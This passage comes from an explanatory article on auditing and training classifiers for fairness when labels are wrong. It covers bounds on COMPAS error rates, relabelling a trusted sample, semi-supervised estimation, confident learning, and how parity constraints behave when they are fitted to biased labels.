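The gaps in error rates remain however many of the 295 hidden recidivists COMPAS flagged, because White defendants' false positive rate stays below 45% and their false negative rate stays above 28%. The gap in false positive rates is wider than ProPublica reported if COMPAS flagged more than 69 of them, and the gap in false negative rates is wider if it flagged fewer than 154. At least one of these must be true, so counting the hidden recidivists cannot shrink both gaps at once. Fogliato and colleagues prove that this holds for any α, as long as the tool flags recorded positives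 more often than recorded negatives.

The positive predictive values could also differ a lot in this scenario. Flags would be equally reliable in both groups only if COMPAS flagged about 33 of the 295. If it flagged more, its flags would be more reliable for white defendants than for Black defendants. The approximate predictive parity that Northpointe relied on would then hold only when measured with the arrest records.

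The difference in arrest rates is not enough to support the defence, because removing that difference in the way described would leave the error rates unequal. This does not show that the two groups reoffend equally often.

### Rankings and calibration

Northpointe also argued that COMPAS ranked defendants equally well in both groups. The usual measure of ranking accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the label is a new arrest, the AUC is about 0.69 for both Black and white defendants.

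The true AUC for white defendants is lowest if the hidden recidivists had the lowest scores among white defendants with no arrest, and highest if they had the highest. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that it lies between 0.63 and 0.76 if 5% of white defendants are hidden recidivists, and between 0.51 and 0.84 if 12% are. The wider range runs from almost useless to quite accurate, so equal ranking accuracy for arrests is weak evidence of equal ranking accuracy for crimes.

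Calibration was fragile too. A chi-squared test compares the arrest rates of Black and white defendants at each of the ten COMPAS scores. The tool passed easily, with a p-value of 0.49, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least as large about half the time. But it would fail if 20 white defendants with a score of 8, less than 1% of all white defendants, were hidden recidivists. The recorded difference between the groups was already largest at that score. If the number hidden at each score were limited to a tenth of the recorded recidivists there, 30 would be enough, spread over scores of 6, 7 and 8.

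These numbers are less alarming than they look because the researchers searched for the most damaging arrangement. Twenty people scattered across the ten scores would do much less damage. A failed test also shows only that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the difference may still be small. In another test, which used logistic regression, COMPAS could fail if 4% of white defendants were hidden recidivists. At 7%, it might fail however they were distributed.

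The same method can also cast doubt on a finding of bias. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing had reported that its risk tool appeared to overestimate the risk for white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues did not have that tool, so they built one from the commission's records of people sentenced between 2004 and 2006. It showed the same pattern, with white offenders having fewer new arrests than Black offenders with the same score. The data recorded 13,552 white offenders as reoffending. The whole miscalibration could be explained if another 1,001 white offenders, or 6.9% of the combined total, had reoffended without being recorded.

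This affects whether the state should lower white offenders' scores, the obvious repair, which would widen the racial difference in scores. If the tool is calibrated and the police missed some white reoffenders, lowering those scores would make it miscalibrated. Whether 6.9% is plausible depends on the offences. Drug arrests probably miss more white offenders, but in the 16-state police data, arrests for robbery and assault missed more Black offenders, a pattern that would make the tool's miscalibration worse than it looks.

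### Objections to the bounds

The bounds are wide because they allow for cases that hardly ever happen, such as COMPAS having flagged all 295 hidden recidivists or none of them. Fogliato and colleagues simulated populations in which the chance of getting caught rose or fell with a person's risk, and the hidden recidivists always ended up on both sides of the threshold. They conclude that the worst-case bounds are probably too cautious.

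An auditor can narrow the range by assuming more. If the police catch the same share of reoffenders in a group whatever their other characteristics, COMPAS should have flagged hidden recidivists as often as recorded ones, 52% of the time for white defendants. This is the middle column of the table above, where 154 of the 295 hidden recidivists were flagged. The false negative rate then stays at its recorded value, the false positive rate falls to 16%, and the AUC is about 0.74.

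The assumption is probably wrong. Someone who commits five robberies is more likely to be arrested than someone who commits one, and probably has a higher score. The hidden recidivists would then have lower scores than the recorded ones, so COMPAS would have missed a larger share of them. That would raise white defendants' false negative rate and widen the gap with Black defendants.

Auditors cannot estimate the share of reoffenders the police miss from the records without similar assumptions. One method assumes that every reoffender in a group is equally likely to be caught, and that some defendants are certain to reoffend. The highest predicted chance of arrest must then equal the share of reoffenders the police catch, so if the highest prediction is 85%, the police miss 15%. Using four types of model on the COMPAS data, Fogliato and colleagues estimated that the police miss 12% to 18%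 of white reoffenders and 7% to 12% of Black reoffenders. A related method, which assumes that a person's characteristics determine exactly whether they reoffend, gave about 55% for white reoffenders and 43% for Black reoffenders. The researchers attribute these results to the false assumptions and the models' poor predictions.

A second objection is that the COMPAS analysis treats the labels of Black defendants as correct. This assumption keeps the mathematics simple, but the bounds can be applied to each group separately. Suppose that up to 10% of each group are hidden recidivists. The false positive rate could then be from 8% to 28% for White defendants and from 31% to 56% for Black defendants. These ranges do not overlap, so the rate is still higher for Black defendants, as ProPublica's main finding states. The false negative ranges, 38% to 58% for White defendants and 23% to 40% for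 Black defendants, overlap slightly. If up to 12% of each group are hidden recidivists, the false positive ranges overlap too. The real share could easily be higher, since most reported robberies do not lead to an arrest.

The analysis also assumes that the police never arrest an innocent person. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reproduced the COMPAS bounds and then made the opposite assumption, that every label error is a false arrest. They consider this less realistic for COMPAS. Correcting for false arrests can only lower the positive predictive value, whereas correcting for hidden recidivists can only raise it. If 74 of the flagged Black defendants with a new arrest (2% of all Black defendants) had committed no crime, the positive predictive value for Black defendants would fall from 63% to 60%, and their false positive rate would rise from 45% to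 47%.

Fawkes and colleagues compute such bounds with a program, without deriving a new formula each time. The auditor draws a diagram of which variables affect which, sets a limit on the share of wrong labels, and adds any other assumptions. The program then searches for the highest and lowest values of the fairness measure among all populations that fit the diagram and the data. The researchers warn that an unrealistic assumption can give a narrow range and false confidence. They advise auditors to start with as few assumptions as possible and add others one at a time, to see which ones affect the result most.

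They applied this method to 14 datasets often used to test fairness methods, training classifiers to satisfy various measures and then calculating how unfair the classifiers might really be. Even a little bias in the data could make a measure uninformative. A classifier trained to satisfy equalized odds on American census data could be as unfair as possible with at most 5% of the labels wrong and 5% of the population missing from the data. Demographic parity was the most robust measure and predictive parity the most fragile, with the error rates in between.

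This ranking comes from a worst-case analysis, in which all the label errors can fall on flagged people in one group. In the COMPAS table, the positive predictive value has a range of 35 percentage points, compared with 25 for the false positive rate and 23 for the false negative rate. The ranking is consistent with the finding that predictive parity gives the correct verdict under even label noise, because that finding applies when errors fall at random on flagged and unflagged people. An auditor with good reason to think the errors are random can therefore trust predictive parity more than the ranking suggests.

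### Relabelling a trusted sample

Bounds stay wide because nobody knows which labels are wrong. An auditor can reduce this uncertainty with a trusted sample, a small set of cases relabelled by a method that should be more accurate than the original one, such as giving each patient a definitive test. If no such test exists, the auditor must separately decide whose judgement to trust.

In the false-gap example, the classifier flags 20% of healthy people in both groups but appears to flag 33.8% of them in group B. The hospital's records list 650 people in group B as healthy, and the classifier flagged 220 of them. The auditor picks 100 of those 220 and 100 of the other 430 at random and tests them all. On average, the tests will find about 55 sick people in the flagged sample and about 7 in the unflagged sample.

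| People in group B recorded as healthy | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the records | 220 | 430 |
| Number tested | 100 | 100 |
| Found to be sick | 55 | 7 |
| Estimated number sick | 121 | 30 |
| Estimated number healthy | 99 | 400 |

If 55% of the flagged sample are sick, about 121 of the 220 flagged people are sick. The same calculation gives 30 sick people among the 430 unflagged. That leaves 99 flagged and 400 unflagged healthy people, so the false positive rate is 99 out of 499, or 19.8%, and the false gap disappears. Adding the 121 and the 30 to the recorded positives gives a true positive rate and a positive predictive value of 80% each, which are also correct.

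The auditor has to sample randomly within the flagged and unflagged groups, but can test a larger share of one than of the other, as long as the calculation scales up each group's results separately. Pooling the 200 results would overestimate the share of people recorded as healthy who are sick, giving 31% instead of the correct 23%.

Testing flagged and unflagged people separately also settles the question that the records left open at the start. In one column of the earlier table, the label errors were unrelated to the predictions, and in the other, the predictions followed the recorded labels. If an audit tested 100 flagged and 100 unflagged people with a healthy record, it would find about 92 sick people among the flagged and 6 among the unflagged in the first case, and about 23 in each group in the second.

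These figures are averages, and a real sample will differ from them by chance. With 100 flagged and 100 unflagged people tested, the standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 23% for the false positive rate. This excludes the recorded 33.8% but is too wide to show that the two groups' rates are exactly equal. With only 20 of each tested, the interval would be about 12% to 28%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the flagged people, because more than half of them have the wrong label and any error in estimating that share directly changes the count of false positives. Testing 160 flagged and 40 unflagged people would therefore narrow the interval slightly.

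The example is also easier than a real audit because all recorded positives and all of group A's labels are correct. An auditor who did not know this would have to test samples of flagged and unflagged people with each recorded label in each group. That makes eight samples, or 800 tests with 100 people in each sample.

Random selection matters more than the size of the sample. Suppose the hospital tests only patients who come back, and sick people are twice as likely to come back as healthy ones. About 71% of the flagged people it tests and 13% of the unflagged people will be sick, and the false positive rate will appear to be 15%. More tests would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues make the same point in *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?* about any labelled sample that does not represent the population. No correction is possible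 without some assumption that limits how the selection could have distorted the data.

To correct for this selection, an auditor has to assume something about how it worked. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues assume that positives and negatives each come in several types, and that the labelled sample contains too many of some types and too few of others. They also assume that, within each type, the labelled cases are like the rest. The auditor can then compare the sample with a representative set of unlabelled cases to work out how much weight each type should get. The method would not help if the patients who came back differed from the others in a way the data do not record.

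### Using cases that nobody has labelled

Trusted labels take a lot of work to produce because someone has to read the file or perform the test. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2026) reports that labelling a single hospital discharge summary can take up to 10 minutes and often involves several experienced clinicians. Medical audits therefore tend to have a few hundred cases with trusted labels and many thousands without.

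A few hundred labelled cases are often too few to estimate a gap between groups. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, drew random samples of 50 to 200 labelled cases from four datasets and used them to estimate the gap in true positive rates. Many estimates were two or three times too large, and a fairly large share had the wrong sign. In a simulation, the smaller group made up 20% of the population, 20% of each group were positive, and the true positive rates were 95% and 90%. Estimating the gap of 5 percentage points to within 1 point, with 95% confidence, took at least 96,000 labels. It took so many because only 4% of those cases, or 3,840, are positives in the smaller group, and only these can be used to estimate that group's true positive rate.

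Unlabelled cases can help because the auditor still knows their scores. If 30% of the labelled people in group B with a score of 0.4 are positive, then about 30% of the unlabelled people in group B with that score should be positive too. Ji and colleagues use the labelled cases to fit a curve for each group that converts scores into chances of a positive label. They then apply the curves to the unlabelled cases and calculate error rates from the results. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible curves, gives more weight to those that fit the labels, and reports a distribution of possible gaps between groups instead of one number. The groups' curves may differ, but the model assumes they are related, so labels from other groups help estimate the curve for a group with few labels.

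Adding unlabelled cases usually made the estimates much more accurate. For a small neural network trained on census data, the estimated gap between men's and women's true positive rates was off by an average of 16 percentage points with 200 labels alone, and by 4 points with the unlabelled cases added. In one small credit dataset, the unlabelled cases made the estimate slightly worse.

However, the curves can have only certain shapes. If the real relationship has a different shape, the estimate will be wrong however many unlabelled cases there are. Ji and colleagues noticed that their intervals became too narrow as the number of labels grew. Gao and Gronsbell tested the method in a simulation where the scores also depended on a characteristic that the curves ignored. Intervals that should have contained the correct gap 95% of the time did so about 70% of the time with 400 labels and less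 than 40% with 1,000. The method also made the classifier look fairer than it was.

Gao and Gronsbell propose a method that avoids this problem. In each group, they fit a regression that predicts the missing label from the classifier's score, whether the classifier flagged the person, and other information such as age or type of insurance. Including the flag makes the predictions right on average for both flagged and unflagged people, even if the regression has the wrong form. The estimated true positive rate is the sum of the predicted probabilities of a positive label for flagged people, divided by the sum for everyone in the group. The estimate approaches the correct value as the number of labels grows, but with a poor regression it may be little more precise than an estimate from the labels alone.

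An audit of a classifier that identifies depression from discharge summaries at a Boston hospital used data from 872 patients with a trusted label and 28,766 without one. It found no statistically significant difference between white and non-white patients in either true or false positive rates. The audit's method reduced the variance of the estimates by at least 43.5%, which reduced the number of labels needed for the same precision by the same proportion.

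These methods compensate for a shortage of labels but don't correct wrong ones. Gao and Gronsbell assume that the labels they have are correct and come from a random sample, as do Ji and colleagues. If an auditor used the hospital's recorded diagnoses as the "good" labels in the false-gap example, the regression would predict recorded diagnoses, and the false positive rate for group B would again come out at 33.8%, with a narrower interval than before. Because every patient has a recorded diagnosis, the auditor can still use it to help predict the trusted label, as long as the trusted labels come from another source.

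### Searching for wrong labels with a model

Some methods are designed to find wrong labels without any trusted ones. The best known is confident learning, which looks for cases where the recorded label conflicts with a model's confident prediction. The auditor divides the data into several parts and scores each part with a model trained on the others, then calculates the average score of the recorded positives and that of the recorded negatives. A recorded negative is suspect if it scores at least as high as the average recorded positive, and a recorded positive is suspect if it scores no higher than the average recorded negative.

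A single model trained on everyone can miss wrong labels in a smaller group. In *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023) simulated a population of 10,000, with 70% in one group and different features indicating a positive in each group. They mislabelled 40% of the smaller group's positives as negative, 20% of the larger group's negatives as positive, and 5% of everyone else. A shared model mostly learned the larger group's pattern and applied it to both groups. Training a separate model for each group found more of the wrong labels and flagged fewer correct ones, and the improvement was greatest in the smaller group.

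An auditor needs to score each case with a model that was not trained on that case's label, because a large neural network can memorize its training data, including the errors. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained image classifiers on datasets in which between 8% and 58% of the labels were wrong. After two passes through the data, the share of cases where the model's prediction differed from the label was close to the real error rate. After 40 passes it was between 0% and 2%, because the models had learned to repeat the wrong labels. An auditor who checked the training labels against such a model would wrongly conclude that nearly all of them were right.

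Confident learning avoids this problem but does less well when the errors follow a pattern. When the researchers moved 40% of the labels in certain categories to a similar category, such as from deer to horse, 77% of the labels that confident learning flagged were wrong. In a harder dataset with 100 categories, 56% were. Their own method was right about 95% of the time. It examines how the trained model would have to change to fit each label, and checks whether another label would suit the image better. They did not test it on errors that differ between groups of people, and in their tests most of the images in each category still had the correct label.

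Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, used confident learning to audit fairness. Segmentation means marking which pixels of an image belong to an object, such as a face or a tumour, so every pixel has a label. In one experiment on 30,000 photographs of faces, they shrank the outlines for some of the women, as a careless annotator might, and left the men's outlines unchanged. Then they compared the percentage of suspect pixels for men and women, without using the original outlines.

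This worked well for moderate bias. The men's percentage stayed at about 3% throughout, while the women's rose from 3.1% with no outlines shrunk to 9.3% with a quarter shrunk and 15.0% with half. The audit also correctly showed that the outlines were too small. An ordinary comparison of accuracy, based on how far the predicted and recorded outlines overlapped, was much less reliable. As the share of shrunken outlines rose from half to three quarters, the gap it measured between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points, while the real gap, measured against the original outlines, rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

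But when the researchers shrank all of the women's outlines, the warning signs became weaker, although the real gap in accuracy was now 21 points. When half of the outlines were intact, the model had enough correct examples to predict larger outlines than the shrunken labels showed. Without any correct examples, it learned to predict smaller outlines for women's faces, so its predictions matched the labels. Holding out part of the data does not help here, because the held-out labels contain the same errors.

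The hospital example shows why no method that uses only the records can solve this problem. Suppose doctors in group B miss 30% of sick patients at random. Most patients with obvious symptoms will have a diagnosis, so the model gives high scores to similar patients without one, and confident learning marks their labels as suspect. Now suppose 150 of the 500 sick patients have unusual symptoms, and doctors miss all of them while diagnosing everyone else. The model learns to classify patients with unusual symptoms as healthy. Its predictions match every label, so confident learning finds no errors, although 150 labels are still wrong.

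A high rate of suspect labels can have causes other than labeling errors. In a set of skin images, Parikh and colleagues found a rate of 27.2% for patients with darker skin and 13.9% for patients with lighter skin before they altered anything. The labels for darker skin might be worse, but the images might also be harder to mark, or the annotators might have drawn outlines in a different style. The researchers therefore describe their results as signs of possible bias, not as estimates of the error rate, and recommend that experts verify a subset of the labels.

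An auditor can use the list of suspect labels to choose cases for relabelling, but also needs a random sample of the other cases. In the hospital where doctors miss everyone with unusual symptoms, the list would be empty, but a definitive test on 100 randomly chosen people recorded as healthy would find about 23 who are sick.

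## What happens when a classifier is trained for parity on faulty labels

Wrong labels lead an auditor to report the wrong error rates. If a developer then trains the classifier to equalize those rates, the wrong labels also change who gets a loan or treatment. Such training can make the classifier less accurate and less equal across groups, but under some conditions it undoes part of the damage the labels caused. The outcome depends mostly on which labels are wrong.

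### How a parity constraint enters training

Ordinary training looks for the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Error counts are hard to minimize directly, so training programs usually minimize a loss, a penalty for each case that grows as the score moves away from the label. Training for equal opportunity adds a condition. Wang and colleagues write the problem as

minimize the number of cases where the prediction differs from the label

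subject to |TPR in group A − TPR in group B| ≤ δ

where δ is the largest gap the developer will accept, such as 2 percentage points. Training for equalized odds adds the same condition for the false positive rate.

The program does not have the true labels, so it uses the recorded ones in both lines. A developer can instead keep the trained model unchanged and choose a separate threshold for each group, as Hardt and colleagues did with credit scores, but the error rates at each threshold are still calculated from the recorded labels. Testing on held-out cases does not reveal the problem if their labels come from the same source as the training labels.

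In the false-gap example, the hospital missed 30% of the sick patients in group B, so the classifier appeared to flag 33.8% of that group's healthy people when it actually flagged 20%. If a developer raised group B's threshold until the recorded figure fell to 20%, the classifier might catch 60% of the group's sick patients and flag 8% of its healthy people. Of the 650 people recorded as healthy, 130 would then count as false positives, but 90 of those would be undiagnosed patients. The recorded false positive rates would match across groups, but a sick person in group B would be less likely to be flagged than a sick person in group A (60% compared with 80%).

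### How the constraint can do harm

Wang and colleagues illustrate the harm with two small datasets. The first has four types of people, two truly positive and two truly negative. Group A has 25 people of each type, all with correct labels. Group B has 100 of each type, but the dataset records 70% of its negatives as positive. A classifier that flagged exactly the true positives would have a recorded true positive rate of 100% in group A but 59% in group B (200 of 340), so an equal opportunity constraint rules it out. According to Wang and colleagues, the best remaining classifier flags one positive type and one negative type. Its recorded true positive rate is 50% in both groups, but it misclassifies half of group A, even though all of that group's labels are correct.

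This example is weaker than it looks. Flagging everyone also makes the recorded rates equal, at 100%, and produces fewer errors on the recorded labels (110 instead of 250). It also misclassifies half of group A, but training without any constraint would produce the same classifier, because 140 of the 250 true negatives are recorded as positive in the pooled data. The damage to group A therefore comes from applying one rule to both groups.

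The second example is more convincing. Group A has 400 people with correct labels, and group B has 600 people, a quarter of whom have wrong labels. Half of each group is truly positive. People of one type are negative in group A but positive in group B, so no single rule can be right about everyone. A classifier trained without constraints flags the two types that are positive in both groups. With the equal opportunity constraint, it stops flagging one of these and instead flags the type that is positive only in group B.

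| | Group A, no constraint | Group A, equal opportunity | Group B, no constraint | Group B, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded true positive rate | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Real true positive rate | 100% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Real accuracy | 100% | 50% | 83% | 83% |

Under the constraint, group A loses half of its correct flags and group B gains none, because the classifier still catches only two of group B's three positive types. The recorded rates are equal, but the real rates differ by 17 points, and group A's is now lower.

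When a dataset records some of a group's negatives as positives, a good classifier's true positive rate looks too low in that group. One way to close the apparent gap is to make the classifier worse in the other group. Wang and colleagues prove an extreme case in which two groups are identical except that one has correct labels and the other has random errors in both directions. If a single rule covers both groups, their recorded true positive rates can be equal only when the classifier flags negatives as often as positives, which makes it useless.

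In an experiment on American census data that came close to this, Wang and colleagues reversed 30% of the women's labels, left the men's labels alone, and trained one classifier with an equal opportunity constraint and one without. The "positive" label is evidently the lower income, since about 89% of the women have it.

| | Women, no constraint | Women, equal opportunity | Men, no constraint | Men, equal opportunity |
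|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 97.1% | 96.4% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| False positive rate | 53.4% | 78.1% | 46.8% | 84.3% |
| Accuracy | 91.6% | 88.3% | 80.4% | 73.0% |

The gap in true positive rates shrank from 4.7 points to 1.8, but only because the classifier now flagged nearly everyone. The men lost more accuracy than the women, although the men's labels were the correct ones.

Other evidence of harm is less clear. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) compares several training methods on photographs of faces with biased labels. One method, FairBatch, adjusts how often training draws from each group to equalize a fairness measure. At the lower of two levels of bias, its accuracy was 80.3%, against 84.8% for ordinary training. Its equalized odds gap was also larger, at 0.123 against 0.088, but that difference is within the variation between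 runs.

### When the constraint helps

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that an equal opportunity constraint can correct for biased training data. Under certain conditions, the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the biased data while satisfying the constraint is also the best possible classifier for the true labels. Even an employer who cared only about accuracy would then have a reason to impose the constraint.

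Suppose two groups of job applicants have 600 people each. In each group, the best possible classifier flags 300 people as suitable, is right about 200 of them, and misses another 100 who are suitable. A biased manager then marks a random 40% of group B's suitable applicants as unsuitable.

| Best possible classifier | Group A | Group B, true labels | Group B, recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 200 | 200 | 120 |
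| False positives | 100 | 100 | 180 |
| False negatives | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| True negatives | 200 | 200 | 240 |
| True positive rate | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 33% | 43% |

The best classifier makes 240 errors in group B on the recorded labels, while a classifier that rejects every applicant in that group makes 180. Ordinary training would therefore reject everyone in group B. Equal opportunity prevents this, because a true positive rate of zero in group B would require the same rate in group A. Rejecting everyone in both groups would save 60 errors in group B but add 100 in group A, so the best classifier makes 40 fewer errors overall.

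The best classifier also passes the required test on the recorded labels. The manager's mistakes reduce both the numerator and the denominator of the true positive rate by 40%, so the rate stays at 67%. The classifier would fail equalized odds, however, because its recorded false positive rates differ, at 33% and 43%.

The proof assumes that the best classifier flags the same share of each group and has the same error rate in each, which makes the base rates equal, and that its errors fall at random. Group A's data must be correct. Group B's data can omit positives and negatives at different rates, but its only wrong labels must be positives recorded as negative at random. The outcomes must not be too hard to predict, and group A must be large enough. If group A had only 300 people in the example, flagging nobody would add 50 errors there and prevent 60 in group B, so even constrained training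 would flag nobody. Blum and Stangl also assume unlimited training data.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to arbitrary data distributions. The extension requires that the most accurate classifier of the kind considered satisfy equal opportunity on the true labels and be robust in a sense that the proof defines. The constraint can therefore recover only a classifier that was already fair.

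Wick, Panda and Tristan reached a similar conclusion by simulation in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019). They started with data whose fair labels they knew, then added increasing label bias and selection bias, which affects who appears in the dataset. They found that fairness can often improve accuracy once they accounted for the bias. Researchers often report that fairness reduces accuracy, but they usually measure accuracy against labels they suspect of bias. In the hiring example, a classifier that rejected all of group B would score better on the manager's labels but worse on the true ones.

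The simulations mostly used demographic parity as the constraint, and the results support it more strongly for label bias than for selection bias. *How to be fair?* (2024) reviews these results and notes that under selection bias, every fairness method in the study failed except one that also used unlabelled cases. The NeurIPS reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) point out that this method assumes the unlabelled cases are fair, and that all the data were synthetic.

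### Which criteria withstand which label errors

Different assumptions about label errors explain the apparent contradiction between Blum and Stangl's result and the examples from Wang and colleagues. Both assume equal base rates, but Blum and Stangl allow only positives to be recorded as negative, which leaves the recorded true positive rate correct. In the examples from Wang and colleagues, negatives are also recorded as positive. This makes that rate wrong, so an equal opportunity constraint can exclude the best classifier.

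Drug arrests might meet Blum and Stangl's condition if the police missed some offenders but never arrested an innocent person. The condition would fail if the police made false arrests in one group. It would also fail if some offenders escaped arrest because of something the classifier uses to predict, such as where they live, because the arrested offenders would then not be typical of all offenders.

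Liao and Naghizadeh compare fairness criteria under each kind of error. In their model, a firm accepts everyone above a score threshold, which can differ between groups. The firm chooses the thresholds that earn it the most on the faulty data while meeting one criterion, then applies them to the real population.

| Criterion used in training | Qualified people in the disadvantaged group recorded as unqualified | Unqualified people in the advantaged group recorded as qualified |
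|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Still holds | Still holds |
| Equal true positive rates | Still holds | Generally fails |
| Equal false positive rates | Fails | Still holds |
| Equalized odds | Generally fails | Generally fails |

Each kind of label error affects the same measures in training as it does in an audit. Neither kind affects demographic parity, but errors in the scores do. If the old data understated the disadvantaged group's exam results, a threshold that equalized selection rates on those data would generally not equalize them on correct results.

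Liao and Naghizadeh tested this on the American credit scores that Hardt and colleagues used, lowering Black applicants' recorded chances of repayment. This widened the gap in false positive rates from under 1 percentage point to about 4 when training tried to equalize those rates, while demographic parity and equal opportunity continued to hold. All the constraints kept the lender from refusing every Black applicant, which it would otherwise have done even at fairly low levels of bias. Tests on census data and German credit data mostly showed the same pattern, except that equal opportunity held in the German data when it should have failed, partly because the advantaged group had few unqualified people whose labels could be wrong.

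A classifier trained on faulty labels can still meet a fairness criterion on the correct labels while making worse decisions. When the data understate the disadvantaged group's qualifications, the thresholds rise for both groups, even under equal opportunity, so the lender refuses good borrowers in each. In Blum and Stangl's model, by contrast, training still yields the best classifier under moderate bias. Everyone that classifier flags is equally likely to be positive, so the bias does not change the decision about anyone. With credit scores, some applicants are always just above the threshold, and any bias pushes some of them below it.

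### Choosing the threshold on faulty labels

*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) shows how much damage the choice of threshold alone can do. The researchers trained a neural network to sort about 192,000 mammograms into lower and higher tissue density. Radiologists had graded density from A to D, and grades C and D counted as positive. The images were grouped by scanner manufacturer: Hologic (89%), GE (8%) and Fujifilm (3%). In each experiment, the researchers relabelled 30% of one group's grade C patients as negative.

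They then set one threshold for all the images so that the overall false positive rate was 10% on a validation set, which is data held back for such choices. They did this once with correct validation labels and once with labels containing the same errors as the training data. In both cases they measured the final error rates against correct labels.

| Group with wrong labels | Its true positive rate if all labels are correct | Threshold set on correct labels | Threshold set on wrong labels |
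|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic (89%) | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| GE (8%) | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Fujifilm (3%) | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |

When the wrong labels were in the Hologic images, the same network found 90% of the dense Hologic images with a threshold set on correct validation labels, and 52% with a threshold set on wrong ones. The arithmetic is the same as for the hospital with missed diagnoses. About 23,000 of the Hologic images were wrongly labelled negative. A classifier that correctly flagged 90% of them, and 10% of the real negatives, would appear to have a false positive rate of about 27%. To lower this to 10%, the researchers had to raise the threshold until the network missed nearly half of the dense images.

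Training caused most of the damage for the two smaller groups. A single overall threshold depends mainly on Hologic images, so correct validation labels could do little for GE or Fujifilm. Stanley and colleagues did not impose a parity constraint. A developer who wanted equal true positive rates could give each group its own threshold, which would help if that group's validation labels were correct. If positives were mislabelled at random, the recorded true positive rate would also be usable, but a target for the false positive rate would be as misleading as it was here.

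### Whether the model can tell the groups apart

The network could identify the scanner's maker perfectly from the image. To test whether this mattered, Stanley and colleagues divided the images into three random groups that the network could not distinguish, and put the wrong labels in one of them. The true positive rate was about 0.91 in all three groups when the threshold was set on correct labels, and about 0.83 in all three when it was set on wrong labels. The errors in one group's labels could not create a gap between groups because the network could not treat that group differently.

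Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, found the same pattern with age, sex, race and skin type. They first trained models to guess the patient's group from a medical image, for eleven combinations of dataset and group. The AUC ranged from 0.642 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.986 for sex in chest X-rays. They then relabelled 25% of one group's positives as negative and trained models to detect disease. Where the AUC for guessing the group was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly in either group. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group generally lost more accuracy the easier it was to identify, while the other group was mostly unharmed.

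Jones and Glocker explain this by writing the best prediction of an image's recorded label as an average of the predictions for each group, weighted by the probability that the patient belongs to that group. If the image contains no information about group, the weights are the same for every patient, and the correct labels in one group dilute the errors in the other. If the group can be identified from the image, the model can learn a separate rule for each group, including one that misses disease in the group with faulty labels.

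Some methods therefore try to hide the group from the model by training it to discard any information that would identify the group. Jones and Glocker prove that discarding information the model would otherwise have used must make predictions worse if the test data have the same distribution as the training data. When the training labels are biased, this drop in performance is not a fault of the method, because on a test set with the same biased labels, a model scores worse for failing to reproduce them. But if disease really looks different in the two groups, the model also loses information it needs.

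### Correcting the loss and the constraint

A developer who knows how often the labels are wrong in each group can account for this during training, as Wang and colleagues do with a three-step method.

The first is to estimate two error rates for each group: m, the share of actual positives recorded as negative, and w, the share of actual negatives recorded as positive. Wang and colleagues estimate these rates with confident learning, using a preliminary model trained on the recorded labels.

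The second step is to change the loss so that the errors cancel out on average. If L₁ is the loss a prediction would have with a positive label and L₀ the loss with a negative label, the corrected losses are

for a recorded positive: [(1 − w) × L₁ − m × L₀] / (1 − m − w)

for a recorded negative: [(1 − m) × L₀ − w × L₁] / (1 − m − w)

Suppose the hospital misses 30% of sick people and never gives a false diagnosis, so m is 0.3 and w is 0. Let the loss be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and suppose the classifier flags 100 sick people, 70 of them diagnosed. Uncorrected training would count 30 errors, one for each undiagnosed patient. With the correction, each undiagnosed patient still counts as 1, but each diagnosed patient counts as −0.3/0.7, or about −0.43. The total is zero, which is correct because all 100 patients are sick, and calculating it does not require identifying the patients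 the hospital missed.

The third step is to correct the constraint. Wang and colleagues replace each group's true positive rate with

(1 − m) × recorded TPR + m × recorded FPR

This formula is correct if the predictions are related to the true labels only through the recorded ones. It is wrong for errors that are unrelated to the predictions. In the false-gap example, it gives 66% for group B instead of 80%, so the "corrected" constraint would try to close a gap that does not exist. For errors of that kind, the developer should solve the weighted-average formulas:

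real TPR = [(1 − b) × recorded TPR − a × recorded FPR] / (1 − a − b)

where a is the share of recorded positives who are really negative and b is the share of recorded negatives who are really positive.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, reversing 10% to 55% of the training labels at rates that differed by group. They trained for equalized odds and used the original test labels to measure the largest gap in true or false positive rates, in percentage points.

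| Dataset | Original training labels | Faulty labels, no correction | Corrected with known error rates | Corrected with estimated error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.5 | 8.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| COMPAS, any arrest, four groups | 5.9 | 12.9 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| COMPAS, violent arrest, four groups | 0.4 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| German credit | 0.7 | 2.7 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| Law school | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

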